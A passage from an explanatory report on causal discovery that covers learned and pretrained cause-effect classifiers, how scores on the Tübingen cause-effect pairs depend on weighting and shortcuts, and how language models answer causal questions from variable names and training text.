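An ordinary classifier then predicts the label from μ. If φ comes from a characteristic kernel, different distributions always have different averages of φ. The method came third in a public competition on cause-effect pairs and won its prize for the fastest code.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* (2015) proves that this approach is consistent and shows how quickly its error falls as data accumulate. As with any i.i.d. test, the guarantee holds only if the training pairs and the new pairs come from the same source. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes the change as replacing assumptions about identifiability with assumptions about learnability. The original obstacle remains for linear-Gaussian pairs, where causal and anticausal examples have opposite labels but identical distributions.

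In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016), Lopez-Paz and other colleagues later applied such a classifier to photographs instead of tables. They trained a network called the Neural Causation Coefficient on labelled pairs. They then applied it to pairs of an object category and a feature that an image network had computed from photographs, to find out whether the feature behaved like a cause or an effect of the object's presence.

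The researchers counted artifact A in an image as a cause of B if removing A would make B disappear more often than removing B would make A disappear, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains. For example, removing a boat from a scene would also remove its reflection, but removing the reflection would leave the boat. They found that features the classifier labelled as effects were consistently related to object features, which belong to the object itself and not to its surroundings. *Treatment Learning Causal Transformer for Noisy Image Classification* (2022) rebuilt the classifier and reports a matching pattern on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where anticausal scores were always higher than causal ones.

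The pattern is weak evidence that the classifier detected causation. Nobody could check the individual answers by intervening on the scenes. Any two features computed from the same photograph have that photograph as a common cause, so the assumption of no confounding fails unless the features are good stand-ins for separate things in the scene. The classifier may also have responded to some other difference between object features and background features, such as the shape of their distributions, which was enough to identify the cause in several of Daniušis's collections.

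### Pretrained models in 2026

Newer models apply the same idea on a much larger scale. CDFM, built by Qiao and colleagues, trains on a stream of newly generated causal models with 2 to 100 variables. The generator varies the functions, noise, rounding and measurement errors, and sometimes hides a common cause. The trained model produces a graph for a new table without further training.

Qiao and colleagues tested whether the theoretical limits still applied after fine-tuning CDFM on pairs of the form y = x + bx³ + noise. On pairs from this family with normal variables and b = 0, accuracy was about 50 per cent, as theory requires. It rose to between 97 and 100 per cent once b had an absolute value of at least 0.1. It also reached 100 per cent for straight lines when the variables were far enough from normal. Because of the fine-tuning, the test shows that the network can learn the boundary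 between decidable and undecidable cases, but not that the general model would recognise an undecidable table.

Another experiment allowed confounding. For linear pairs with a hidden common cause, a fine-tuned CDFM had to decide whether X also caused Y, Y also caused X, or neither. It identified up to 86 per cent of the pairs with no direct effect, but at most 66 per cent of those with one.

A network trained on simulated data is at serious risk of learning shortcuts specific to the simulator. In many simulators, variance tends to grow along the causal order, as in Y := X + E, where the effect has twice the variance of the cause. A network could learn to pick the column with the smaller variance as the cause, and would then fail if someone changed the units. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) standardises each column to prevent this, and shuffles the order of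 the columns so that the network cannot use position as a clue. The paper describes the training data as a prior, since the choice of simulated models determines which causal relationships the network treats as likely.

FoundCause also receives 45 statistics for each pair of variables, including measures of asymmetry. When Blöbaum and colleagues retrained it without these statistics, its average F₁ score on 14 datasets with many variables fell from 0.53 to 0.17. F₁ combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. Removing only the asymmetric statistics lowered the average to 0.51, probably because a third variable often reveals the direction in larger tables. These results suggest that the network gets much of its ability from statistics that people designed and has not learned good replacements for them from the raw numbers.

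Another strategy uses a pretrained model only for the regression. Klippert and colleagues do this with TabPFN-3, a network pretrained to predict missing columns in tables, and keep the explicit test of whether the residuals are independent of the input. The causal conclusion therefore still depends on a stated assumption about noise. Over 19 collections of pairs, most of them simulated, average accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with a traditional curve-fitting method. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports that a trained decoder could extract some causal information from the middle layers of an earlier TabPFN. As with other decoding results, this doesn't show that the network uses the information.

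Language models can do a version of the task from numbers alone. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) uses them to estimate how probable two sequences of events are, and infers the causal direction from those probabilities. The method replaces the events with random codes so the model cannot rely on the meaning of their names. It reached an average F₁ of 92 per cent on synthetic sequences.

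## The Tübingen pairs and what a score on them means

The causal direction of a simulated pair is known because someone wrote the equations that generated it, but success on simulated pairs does not show that a method works on real-world data. To test that, researchers mostly use the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection named after the German city where a Max Planck Institute maintains it.

### From eight pairs to 108

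The collection began as a task in a 2008 competition. Mooij and Janzing, in *Distinguishing between cause and effect*, describe its eight pairs: four from German weather stations, three from measurements of sea snails, and one comparing the ages and hourly wages of American workers. They knew of three existing methods that could attempt the task. The additive noise method got 6 pairs right, and the other two got 2 and 3. The task received six entries, and the winners, Zhang and Hyvärinen, got all eight pairs right.

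Random guessing would get all eight pairs right once in 256 attempts, so the result was encouraging. But the eight pairs had only four different causes: altitude, longitude, the age of a snail and the age of a worker. A method that happened to suit the altitude data could get three answers right at once.

Another team noticed that some variables appeared in several pairs, and exploited this shortcut in the benchmark by applying conventional methods, which need more than two columns. Mooij and Janzing accepted the entry but called the overlap a weakness of the task, because they had wanted to test what can be inferred from two columns alone.

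By 2016, when Mooij and colleagues published their comparison of methods in a journal, the collection had grown to 100 pairs from 37 datasets. The new pairs included the ingredients and strength of concrete, the eruptions of a geyser, and the weight and fuel consumption of cars. The Max Planck Institute's *Database with cause-effect pairs* now has 108. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) lists the eight newest, most of which come from small experiments. In one, the cause is the grey value of a pixel on a screen and the effect is the reading of a light sensor in front of it.

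### How the compilers chose the true directions

The institute warns on its page that it does not guarantee that every stated direction is correct. The compilers could rarely intervene on the systems behind their data, so they picked pairs whose direction seemed obvious from the meaning of the variables. They then justified each choice, usually by imagining an intervention.

For altitude and temperature, they imagine lifting a thermometer with a balloon. They also consider whether latitude might be a confounder, since Germany's mountains are in the south. But this would tend to make high stations warmer, and they are colder, so latitude cannot explain the correlation.

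Another clear pair comes from a psychology experiment. People saw artificial faces that ranged on a scale from 0 (female) to 14 (male) and judged the sex of each one. The experimenters set each face's position on the scale, so we don't need to imagine an intervention.

Other pairs are more debatable, such as the temperatures inside and outside a house, recorded every five minutes for about 56 days. Mooij and colleagues accept that each affects the other, but label the outside temperature as the cause because they expect its effect to be stronger. This conflicts with their assumption that only one variable causes the other. The outside thermometer was also in direct sunlight, which could have warmed the house too.

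Another pair lists the daily stock returns of Hang Seng Bank as a cause of HSBC's, because HSBC owned 60 per cent of Hang Seng. But economic news from Hong Kong is an obvious confounder, because it would move both share prices on the same day.

The right answer can also depend on where the data came from. One entry lists symptoms as the cause and a disease classification as the effect, although diseases cause symptoms. This is correct because a medical expert invented the patients to test a diagnostic program and classified them based on their symptoms.

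### Why some pairs count for less

Eight of the 100 pairs compare the latitude of a country's capital with life expectancy, for men and women in four periods. A method that gets one of them right will probably get them all right. Mooij and colleagues therefore give the pairs from each dataset equal weights that add up to 1. If cₘ is 1 for a correct answer on pair m and 0 otherwise, and wₘ is the pair's weight, the score is:

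weighted accuracy = Σ wₘcₘ / Σ wₘ

Each of the seven snail pairs has a weight of 1/7, and each of the twelve pairs from United Nations statistics, including the life-expectancy pairs, has a weight of 1/12. The comparison of methods left out five pairs in which a variable consists of several numbers. Of the remaining 95 pairs, 17 are each the only pair from their dataset, and together they have nearly half of the total weight. An error on one of these 17, such as the pair of inside and outside temperatures, lowers the score by almost 3 percentage points, while an error on a snail pair lowers it by 0.4.

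### Too few pairs for a significant result

Mooij and colleagues scored methods by forced decision, so each method had to choose a direction for every pair. The original additive noise method reached 63 ± 10 per cent and a variant reached 69 ± 10 per cent, but the difference was not significant.

For a method that guesses on n independent pairs, the standard deviation of the score is 50/√n percentage points. With the 37 weighted pairs the paper counts, this is 8.2 points. A score of 65 per cent is then 1.8 standard deviations above 50, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for a single method.

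The paper compared 37 methods and variants, and the best of so many may look good by luck. The standard correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of a false alarm by 37, which raises the threshold to 3.2 standard deviations. For 65 per cent to pass, n must satisfy:

15 / (50/√n) ≥ 3.2

This gives about 114 pairs, close to the paper's estimate of about 120. With only 37, a method would need to score about 76 per cent. The figure of 37 is slightly too high, because two of the datasets contain only pairs with zero weight. Mooij and colleagues concluded that collecting more pairs was more urgent than inventing more methods, but the collection has gained only eight pairs since.

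### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Published scores are hard to compare because each paper chooses its own pairs and rules. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) re-ran several methods with forced decisions and the official weights, and added a deliberately simple competitor. It sorts each column by the other, compresses the results with an ordinary file compressor, and checks which order gives the smaller file. The table compares Stienstra's results with those of Brogueira and Figueiredo, and with the weighted and unweighted scores that Blöbaum and colleagues report alongside their FoundCause model. All figures are percentages.

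| Method | Stienstra | Brogueira and Figueiredo | Blöbaum and colleagues, weighted | Blöbaum and colleagues, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE (description length) | 77.2 | 71.5 | – | – |
| File compressor | 74.7 | – | – | – |
| Regression error | 70.7 | 70.2 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| Information-geometric, equal ranges | 66.1 | 65.1 | – | – |
| SLOPPY (also designed for two columns) | – | – | 69.8 | 60.3 |
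| FoundCause (pretrained) | – | – | 68.4 | 76.5 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | – | – | 57.4 | 67.6 |

Stienstra works alone and devised one of the competitors, so it matters whether other papers report similar scores. The scores for the regression-error and information-geometric methods are within about a point of Brogueira and Figueiredo's. SLOPE also did best among the nine methods Brogueira and Figueiredo tested, but its score was nearly 6 points lower than in Stienstra's test. Stienstra ran the developers' code, while Brogueira and Figueiredo wrote their own from the published description. The other papers provide no check on the compressor.

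The evidence that the compressor beats guessing is weaker than Stienstra's reported p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ implies. That p-value is what 76 correct answers on 102 independent pairs would give, but the compressor got only 68 pairs right, and reached 74.7 per cent because its correct answers had larger weights. The pairs are also not independent. Treating the score as a result on 37 independent pairs gives a p-value of about 0.003, which is still good evidence for a single method that its author fixed in advance.

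The differences in score between the leading methods are too small to rank them. On the 100 pairs supplied with SLOPE's code, the compressor scored 76.0 per cent and SLOPE scored 77.2. Getting a single full-weight pair right adds more than twice that difference to a method's score. But one method was right and the other wrong on 34 of the 100 pairs, so similar scores do not mean that two methods detect the same thing.

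The method that won in 2008 did worse on the larger collection, where an implementation that Brogueira and Figueiredo took from a public repository scored 44.5 per cent. The implementation may partly explain the low score, but the result also shows that little could be concluded from eight pairs.

### How the rules change the score

Papers have used between 95 and 108 of the pairs, and the choice can affect the score. The information-geometric method, for example, scored around 80 per cent in 2012 but did much worse on the 2016 collection. Mooij and colleagues suggest that the larger set and their stricter weights explain the drop.

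Weighting the pairs can reverse a ranking. FoundCause got 78 of 102 pairs right and the compressor got 68, a lead of almost 10 percentage points for FoundCause, but the compressor leads by more than 6 points in weighted accuracy. Blöbaum and colleagues acknowledge that FoundCause's errors tend to fall on pairs with large weights. The weighted score is a better guide to how a method would do on a new dataset, because the simple count credits a method seven times for getting much the same snail data right. But the weighted score depends heavily on a few pairs.

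SLOPE's score of 77.2 per cent is lower than its published 82.4 mostly because of abstentions. SLOPE can abstain when the evidence is weak, and it did so on two pairs in its developers' stored results. Stienstra found that leaving these pairs out gives 81.7 per cent. The arithmetic implies that both pairs had full weight and that the 77.2 per cent counts both as errors. Choosing an answer at random for each would have given SLOPE about 80 per cent on average.

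The effect is larger when a method answers only where it is most confident. The compressor's weighted accuracy was:

| Share of pairs answered, most confident first | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 88.4% |
| 75% | 78.2% |
| 100% | 74.7% |

A method that abstains on uncertain pairs is useful, but an 88 per cent score on half of the pairs isn't comparable with a 75 per cent score on all of them. Papers also differ in how they score pairs that a method cannot decide. Blöbaum and colleagues give half a point for each, while Mooij and colleagues and Stienstra give none.

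Tuning also affects the score. The regression-error method requires the user to choose a type of curve to fit, and its developers reported results for the type that did best on the pairs. According to Stienstra, choosing the type in advance lowers the score to between 63 and 65 per cent. Blöbaum, who helped to develop the method, and his colleagues got 63.7 per cent with a cubic polynomial. Stienstra got 70.7 per cent, but used the type of curve that did best on real data in the original paper, which breaks the re-evaluation's rule against tuning.

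Technical choices that seem minor can change a method's score by more than ten percentage points. Brogueira and Figueiredo ran the additive noise method with a faster independence test than usual and slightly different settings, and got 39.7 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in 2016. In Stienstra's tests, the information-geometric method fell from 66.1 to 54.5 per cent when its reference distribution changed from uniform to normal.

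Some quoted scores are wrong. Papers often quote 77.5 per cent for the regression-error method, but Stienstra could not find this figure in the original paper. The closest figure there was 77.72 per cent, for a different method on simulated data.

### Shortcuts in the collection

Mooij and colleagues found that a very crude rule did about as well as the original information-geometric method. For each column, calculate:

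r = (largest value − smallest value) / standard deviation

The rule labels the column with the smaller r as the cause. An evenly spread column has an r of about 3.5, while 1,000 normally distributed values typically have an r of about 6.5. The rule doesn't use the relationship between the columns, so shuffling the values in one of them would not change the result. It remained accurate when the researchers slightly altered the real data, but it did no better than chance on their simulated pairs.

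The rule may reflect a real tendency, for example because many influences can act on an effect and occasionally combine to produce extreme values. But the spread of a cause often depends on how people collected the data. The causes in the Tübingen pairs include the hour of the day and the week of a measurement, which are evenly spread because people took readings at regular intervals. Choosing different weather stations could change r for altitude without changing how altitude affects temperature, so a method that relies on r is using a shortcut.

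How coarsely a variable is recorded is another clue to whether it is the cause. Many of the causes take few values, such as the number of rings in a snail's shell, the hour of the day, or whether a day is a holiday. The effects paired with them, such as shell weight, temperature and the number of cars on a road, usually take many more. Exceptions include the experiment with faces, where the effect is one of two answers, but a rule that picked the column with fewer distinct values as the cause might well beat chance, and would make a useful control.

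Mooij and colleagues showed how sensitive some methods are to repeated values. They scaled every column to a standard deviation of 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹. In a column of altitudes with a standard deviation of 300 metres, this noise would typically change a value by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. It still reduced the accuracy of two original versions of the information-geometric method to chance.

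One of these versions averages the logarithms of the gaps between neighbouring values and leaves out repeated values. The noise turns each repeat into a gap of around 10⁻⁹, whose logarithm is about −21, compared with −7 for a gap of 0.001. A column with many repeats then appears tightly clustered, and the method labels the more tightly clustered column as the effect. If causes have more repeats than effects, the noise should push the method towards wrong answers. This fits another of the paper's results, that the method's AUC fell below the 0.5 expected from guessing when the researchers ranked its answers by confidence.

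The order of the columns is a clue too. In Mooij and colleagues' published list, the first variable is the cause in 70 of the 95 scored pairs. Always choosing the first column would get 74 per cent of the pairs right, or 72 per cent when the pairs are weighted, which is better than the original additive noise method. Most methods treat the two columns alike and can't exploit this. But a program that chose the first column whenever the evidence was tied would gain from it, and so could a network trained on the pairs in their published order.

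Part of the compressor's score also comes from the shapes of the individual columns. Replacing the values in each column with their ranks, as Daniušis does, lowered its score by 16 points. Stienstra also applied it to noise-free relationships that work equally well in both directions, where it should have been right half the time. It was right 27.6 per cent of the time on average, with 78 per cent for one S-shaped curve and 0 per cent for a cubic one. Stienstra concludes that the score reflects both a real signal and an effect of rounding the data to 256 levels.

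Some measures of a single column are uninformative. In their later paper on description length, Brogueira and Figueiredo tested four methods using only the part of each that describes the columns separately. The AUCs on the Tübingen pairs were 0.49 to 0.56, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 for the full methods. This gap fits their argument that the methods decide mainly by how well one column predicts the other.

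That doesn't make the relationship they detect a general sign of causation. SLOPE had the highest score in Stienstra's comparison, but got only 45 to 47 per cent right on three simulated collections. We can't tell from the Tübingen scores alone whether the simulations are unrealistic or SLOPE depends on features peculiar to the real pairs.

### Are the rows independent?

Most of these methods assume that the rows of a table are independent draws from one distribution. Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that exchangeability, which requires only that the order of the rows carries no information, describes real data better. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two urns with different proportions of black and white balls, then repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. The order of the colours doesn't matter, but each draw gives an observer a clue about which urn was picked, and therefore about the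 next draw.

They searched the collection for unrecorded influences whose distribution is unknown, such as genes in the case of age and height. They judged 74.4 per cent of the datasets to be exchangeable in this sense and 15.3 per cent to be time series. They found no clear influence of this kind in the other 10.3 per cent.

The larger figure matters less than it seems. Once the urn is picked, the draws are independent, and the observer just doesn't know the mixture. Likewise, one table of exchangeable rows looks the same as independent draws from an unknown distribution, which most methods already assume. The time series are a more practical problem. The 16,382 readings of inside and outside temperature came five minutes apart, so neighbouring rows are nearly identical and the table contains far less information than its length suggests.

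Brogueira and Figueiredo also built a generator of simulated pairs based on their model. They adjusted its mixture of functions and distributions until nine existing methods scored about the same on the simulated pairs as on the real ones. To test this, they left each method out of the adjustment in turn and compared its scores on the two collections. The average difference was about 5 points, compared with 7 to 18 for four older simulated collections.

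They then trained a neural network only on the simulated pairs. It averaged 67.0 per cent on the Tübingen pairs, although the result varied considerably with the network's random starting point. They take the average as evidence that their simulated pairs are realistic.

However, the Tübingen pairs had already influenced the training data, because the researchers adjusted the mixture of simulated data to match methods' scores on those pairs. They also chose one setting of that adjustment to improve the network's own results. If a method's score on the real pairs depends on a shortcut, matching that score may build the same shortcut into the simulation. The 67.0 per cent therefore does not cleanly measure what a network can learn from simulated causes and effects.

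Overlap between collections is a related risk. One older collection, made for a competition on cause-effect pairs, includes real data from Tübingen, so the training data of a model trained on it would include some of the test questions.

### What a correct arrow leaves open

A score on these pairs measures how often a method finds the direction of causation when one variable is known to cause the other. No pair has "neither" as its correct answer, so the score does not measure how a method handles confounding. The storks and births from the start of this report would be a good test of that, but they could not be in the collection because neither causes the other.

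This omission seems to matter, because FoundCause scored 76.5 per cent on the Tübingen pairs but did poorly on a separate test of detecting hidden common causes. Blöbaum and colleagues hid 15 per cent of the variables in each of 14 datasets and had FoundCause predict which pairs of the remaining variables shared a hidden cause. Its F₁ score was 0.087, and two other methods did slightly worse.

Stienstra compared 500 simulated pairs with a direct cause and 500 with only a hidden common cause. The compressor was much less confident about the confounded pairs, and 96 per cent of the pairs in its most confident quarter had a direct cause. SLOPE was slightly more confident about the confounded pairs. Both methods would still return an arrow for every pair under forced decision. The compressor's low confidence is promising as a warning of confounding, but nobody can test it on the Tübingen pairs.

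The score doesn't measure the size of an effect either. If there is no confounding and the arrow is right, P(Y|do(x)) equals P(Y|x), and an ordinary regression would show what an intervention does. But real pairs are often confounded. Mooij and colleagues put the cooling effect of altitude at roughly 1°C per 100 metres. Suppose that stations 1,000 metres higher tend to be in regions that are 1°C warmer for other reasons. A regression would then show them as 9°C colder instead of 10°C. A method that chose altitude as the cause would still get full marks, but the regression would underestimate the effect of moving a thermometer uphill by a tenth. Confounding can also reverse the sign of the apparent effect, as with the hospital's drug.

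Counterfactual questions require still more. As in the drug example, even if we knew the correct average effect, we could not tell whether a particular block of concrete that cracked would have held with more cement.

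## Language models that are told the variable names

A language model that receives only the names of the variables in the first Tübingen pair, "altitude" and "temperature", can answer from what it has read. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, use this pair to show that the same causal relationship can reach a learner either as measurements or as a sentence in an encyclopedia. The two versions are very different tests:

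| | Numbers only | Names only |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Two unlabelled columns | "Altitude" and "temperature" |
| Question | Which column is the cause? | Does altitude cause temperature? |
| Basis for an answer | An assumption about functions or noise | Text about mountains and weather |
| Effect of changing the measurements | The answer may change | None |
| Effect of renaming the variables X and Y | None | Nothing is left to go on |

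Only the first version tests whether a method can infer causal direction from samples. The second tests causal knowledge, here whether the model has learned in training that higher places are colder. An additive noise method may get this pair right with no information about mountains, and a model that answers correctly from the names may be unable to infer the direction from the numbers.

Researchers word questions about named variables in various ways. The prompt in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) tells the model that it is an expert and lets it answer that neither variable affects the other, or that it doesn't know. Zečević and colleagues tried five wordings, and the causal graph they got from GPT-3 sometimes changed considerably with the wording.

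Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, gave GPT-3 the names and descriptions of the variables in the Tübingen pairs, with a few worked examples. They added the model's preference for one direction to a score from a method that uses only the data:

combined score = log [P(X→Y given the names) / P(Y→X given the names)] + score from the data

The variable names alone gave 83.5 per cent accuracy, the regression-error method alone gave 58.7 per cent, and the two together gave 84.5 per cent, so adding the data to the names raised accuracy by about one percentage point. A fair test should present each pair in both orders, because always choosing the first variable in the published list is right 74 per cent of the time.

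The compilers of the Tübingen pairs relied on the same kind of knowledge for the official answers, so a high score with names mostly shows that a model's answers match their common sense. Zečević and colleagues argue that some pairs make such scores meaningless, and cite one that links the week of a measurement to the protein content of cows' milk. The direction of that pair is clear, since changing the milk can't change the date. But the pair is a weak test, because many causes in the collection are times, ages or places, and a rule that always picked such a variable would probably do well without any knowledge of the subject.

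*Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports that language models rely on variable names even when their task is to predict numbers. A model shown both the names and the numbers could therefore give a correct causal answer from the names alone. Swapping the column headings would reveal this, because a method that used the numbers would still choose the same column of measurements.

### How often the training text states a fact

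Most developers don't publish the text they train on. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, used two models whose training text is public, OLMo-7b-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1. They took 1,900 causal relations from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge, and 814 from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web. They reversed each relation to make a false one, and asked the models about both. They also counted how often each model's training text contained the exact statement that A causes B, grouped the relations by this count, and compared the groups' average accuracy:

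| Model and collection | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, ConceptNet | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| OLMo, CauseNet | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| BLOOM, ConceptNet | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| BLOOM, CauseNet | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The rank correlation is 1 if accuracy always rises with the number of mentions, however unevenly. The linear correlation is 1 only if accuracy rises in a straight line, so we would expect the lower figures in that column if the first mentions help most. Both coefficients are calculated from averages over a few groups, which hides the variation between individual relations, so they probably overstate how well frequency predicts any single answer.

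A frequently mentioned relation may also be easier for some other reason, such as involving simpler concepts. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between made-up words like "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of these relations 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into ordinary documents and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with each increase. Because they set the number of mentions themselves, the experiment is much better evidence that repetition improves the answers.

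False statements have the opposite effect. In OLMo's training text, the statement that smoking causes lung cancer appears 13,652 times, and the reverse appears 99 times. The models were generally less likely to confirm a true relation if the reversed statement was relatively common. The same happened with the made-up words when the researchers added reversed or negated statements. On average, correct causal statements were about 12 times as common as incorrect ones in the two collections of training text, so a model that repeats the more common statement will usually be right about familiar relations.

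### Remembering a benchmark

A language model may answer a benchmark question correctly by recalling the benchmark itself rather than general knowledge, such as the fact that smoking causes cancer. Feng and colleagues cite a finding by Kıcıman and colleagues that GPT-4, given part of a data table from the Tübingen collection, could reproduce 61 per cent of the rest. This is strong evidence that the tables were in its training data. The tables don't state which column is the cause, but training data that included them may well have included the published answers too.

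Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, looked for similar signs in benchmarks with larger causal graphs. Given only a dataset's name, the model they tested listed every variable in three of six well-known graphs. Nobody could work out such a list by causal reasoning. The model listed none of the variables in four newer graphs, which the researchers had chosen because the graphs appeared after the training data of the models to be evaluated.

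A method that uses only a language model had an F₁ score of 0.93 on Asia, an old medical graph, and 0.54 on a newer graph about Alzheimer's disease. Memorisation probably explains part of the gap, but the newer graph is also harder. It contains every link that at least two of five experts accepted, and the experts disagreed a lot.

*DMCD* (2026) found no evidence that memorised graphs explained the performance of a system that uses a language model to build causal graphs from descriptions of the variables. In one test, the researchers removed the descriptions and left only neutral names such as X₁, which should not have hurt a system that had memorised the graph.

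Seeing a causal statement during training doesn't guarantee any benefit. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested seven models on more than 18,000 sentences, made up of concluding sentences from medical abstracts on PubMed and paraphrases of them. Half the original sentences came from The Pile, a public collection of training text, and half from abstracts too recent for the models to have seen. The models had to classify each sentence as claiming a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

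The six models trained on The Pile scored between 17.5 and 25.1 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Their scores on seen and unseen sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. In another test, the models chose the original wording over paraphrases 24.8 per cent of the time, which the researchers interpret as no preference.

The results don't establish what Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude, which is that the models lack a structured causal representation and that more exposure to examples would not have helped. A model that can't do the task can't show a benefit from earlier exposure to the sentences, and four of the seven models had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers acknowledge that reliable memorisation can take more than a hundred repetitions, so their result is compatible with that of Feng and colleagues, whose models did better on relations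 that appeared many times in their training data. The tasks also differ, since classifying what a sentence claims doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true.

### Related variables and direct causes

An arrow in a causal graph means that one variable affects another directly. If viral exposure causes infection, and infection causes a positive test, the graph should have no arrow from exposure to the test. But a graph that left out infection would need that arrow. Whether an arrow belongs therefore depends on which other variables are in the graph, so general knowledge about the two variables it would connect isn't enough.

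Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, put this question to 12 models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, for every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs. The models wrongly reported a direct effect for:

- 40.0 per cent of pairs in which the first variable affected the second only indirectly;
- 36.0 per cent of pairs in which the true arrow ran the other way;
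- 28.2 per cent of the remaining pairs without an arrow.

In the first two groups, more than 80 per cent of these errors came with a stated confidence of at least 80 per cent. On Hepar2, a large medical graph, the bigger models found 59 per cent of the true arrows, but only about one in twelve of the arrows they proposed was correct. Using a single question that offered both directions and "no direct effect" as answers did not eliminate the problem. The models seem much better at identifying which variables are related than at identifying which causes which.

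The same paper checks whether the models had memorised the graphs. Each model received a graph's source and a description of its subject, and was asked to list the variables. The researchers flagged a model if it gave about the right number of variables and named more than 85 per cent of the true ones. This happened in 5 of the 72 combinations of model and graph, all with AsiaM, a seven-variable graph on which the models also had their best scores.

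A flag doesn't prove that a model memorised the graph, because it might guess six of seven variables from the description. Passing the check doesn't show that the answers came from reasoning either, since a model may have read about each link separately without seeing the graph. But the check makes it unlikely that memorised graphs explain the main results, because the models also proposed too many arrows on the other five graphs.

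### Stories that run backwards or defy common sense

A story can state causal relationships that a model has never read about, or that contradict what it has read. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn causal chains into short stories. In one, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. Some stories told the events in causal order and others started with the last effect. The stories were clear enough for three graduate students to reconstruct the causal order of more than 98 per cent of a sample of 150.

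GPT-4o did very well when the story told events in causal order, but much worse when it told them in reverse, especially with long causal chains. It tended to treat the event mentioned first as the cause. This shortcut can work because people often mention causes before effects.

In other stories, the chain contradicted common sense. A stressful job led to lack of sleep, which led to increased happiness. Yamin and colleagues also used real causal links from CauseNet that the model considered atypical, such as a chain from the erosion of a stream bank to higher prices. The table shows accuracy on questions about whether one event in a story caused another:

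| Source of the sentences | Story and prior knowledge | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer from an extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Agree | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Language model | Conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web pages | Agree | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web pages | Conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model first wrote down the story's whole causal graph, and a simple program then read the answer from the graph. The high scores show that the model could extract the relationships from the text. It failed to use them when it answered directly, much as the Waterbirds networks had learned to recognise birds but still relied on the background. With the backward stories, the graph no longer helped when the model answered from both the story and its own graph.

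The students' task resembled extracting the graph, which the model also did well. Their 98 per cent score is therefore not a human baseline for the direct questions. People might also hesitate to agree that a stressful job causes happiness. The models date from 2024, so the scores don't show how current models would do.

Models do sometimes take account of what they are told. Feng and colleagues asked about causal relations in different circumstances, such as light rain in a city with good drains. In one set of questions, GPT-4o confirmed 69 per cent of the relations without any context, 92 per cent in a scenario meant to strengthen them and 27 per cent in one meant to weaken them. Those scenarios gave the model a reason that common sense would accept, whereas the stories in the other experiment required it to set common sense aside.

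### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević and colleagues argue that language models "are not causal", even though they sometimes answer causal questions correctly. Their argument has three premises:

1. Language models train on text and not on physical measurements, so they cannot infer the mechanisms that produced the measurements.
2. They contain no explicit causal assumptions, such as the equations of a structural causal model.
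3. Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem rules out inferring the effects of interventions from observations alone.

They explain the correct answers by pointing out that text contains causal facts, so a model can learn that a question about altitude and temperature goes with a certain answer, just as it learns other associations between words. They conjecture that a language model gets a causal question right only by parroting a fact from its training text, and only when repeating that fact was the best way to reduce the training loss.

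They formalise this with what they call a meta structural causal model, whose observations include answers to questions about interventions in another model. In their example, countries that eat a lot of chocolate win more Nobel prizes because national wealth drives both. Suppose three fair coins decide whether a country is rich, has a taste for chocolate and has a talent for science. It eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and has the taste, and wins many prizes if it is rich and has the talent. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share at a quarter. A reader can't infer this from consumption and prize figures alone, but can from a text that states the causal graph.

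This example weakens the third premise. The theorem applies to learning from observations of the variables alone, without causal assumptions. Training text also contains people's causal assumptions and reports of their experiments, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model learning the effects of interventions from that text. Zečević and colleagues call this a possible "loop hole" but still list the theorem among their reasons for thinking that language models are not causal.

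The second premise is true but proves little, because a network may represent variables and mechanisms that nobody wrote into it. The Othello network described earlier had no explicit board, but it used an internal representation of one. The first premise also applies to people, since most of those who know that mountains are cold have never compared readings from weather stations.

The conjecture about recitation has better support. Feng and colleagues' experiment with made-up words shows that repeating a causal statement makes a model more likely to answer correctly. It doesn't show that this is the only way models succeed, and some of Zečević and colleagues' own results suggest it isn't. They told models that one imaginary thing caused another, using names such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and asked what followed. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 can't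 have read that a Quab causes a Blaong, so it must have applied a more general pattern to the statements in the question. Six easy questions don't show how far that ability extends, but they are evidence against the claim that every correct answer repeats a fact.

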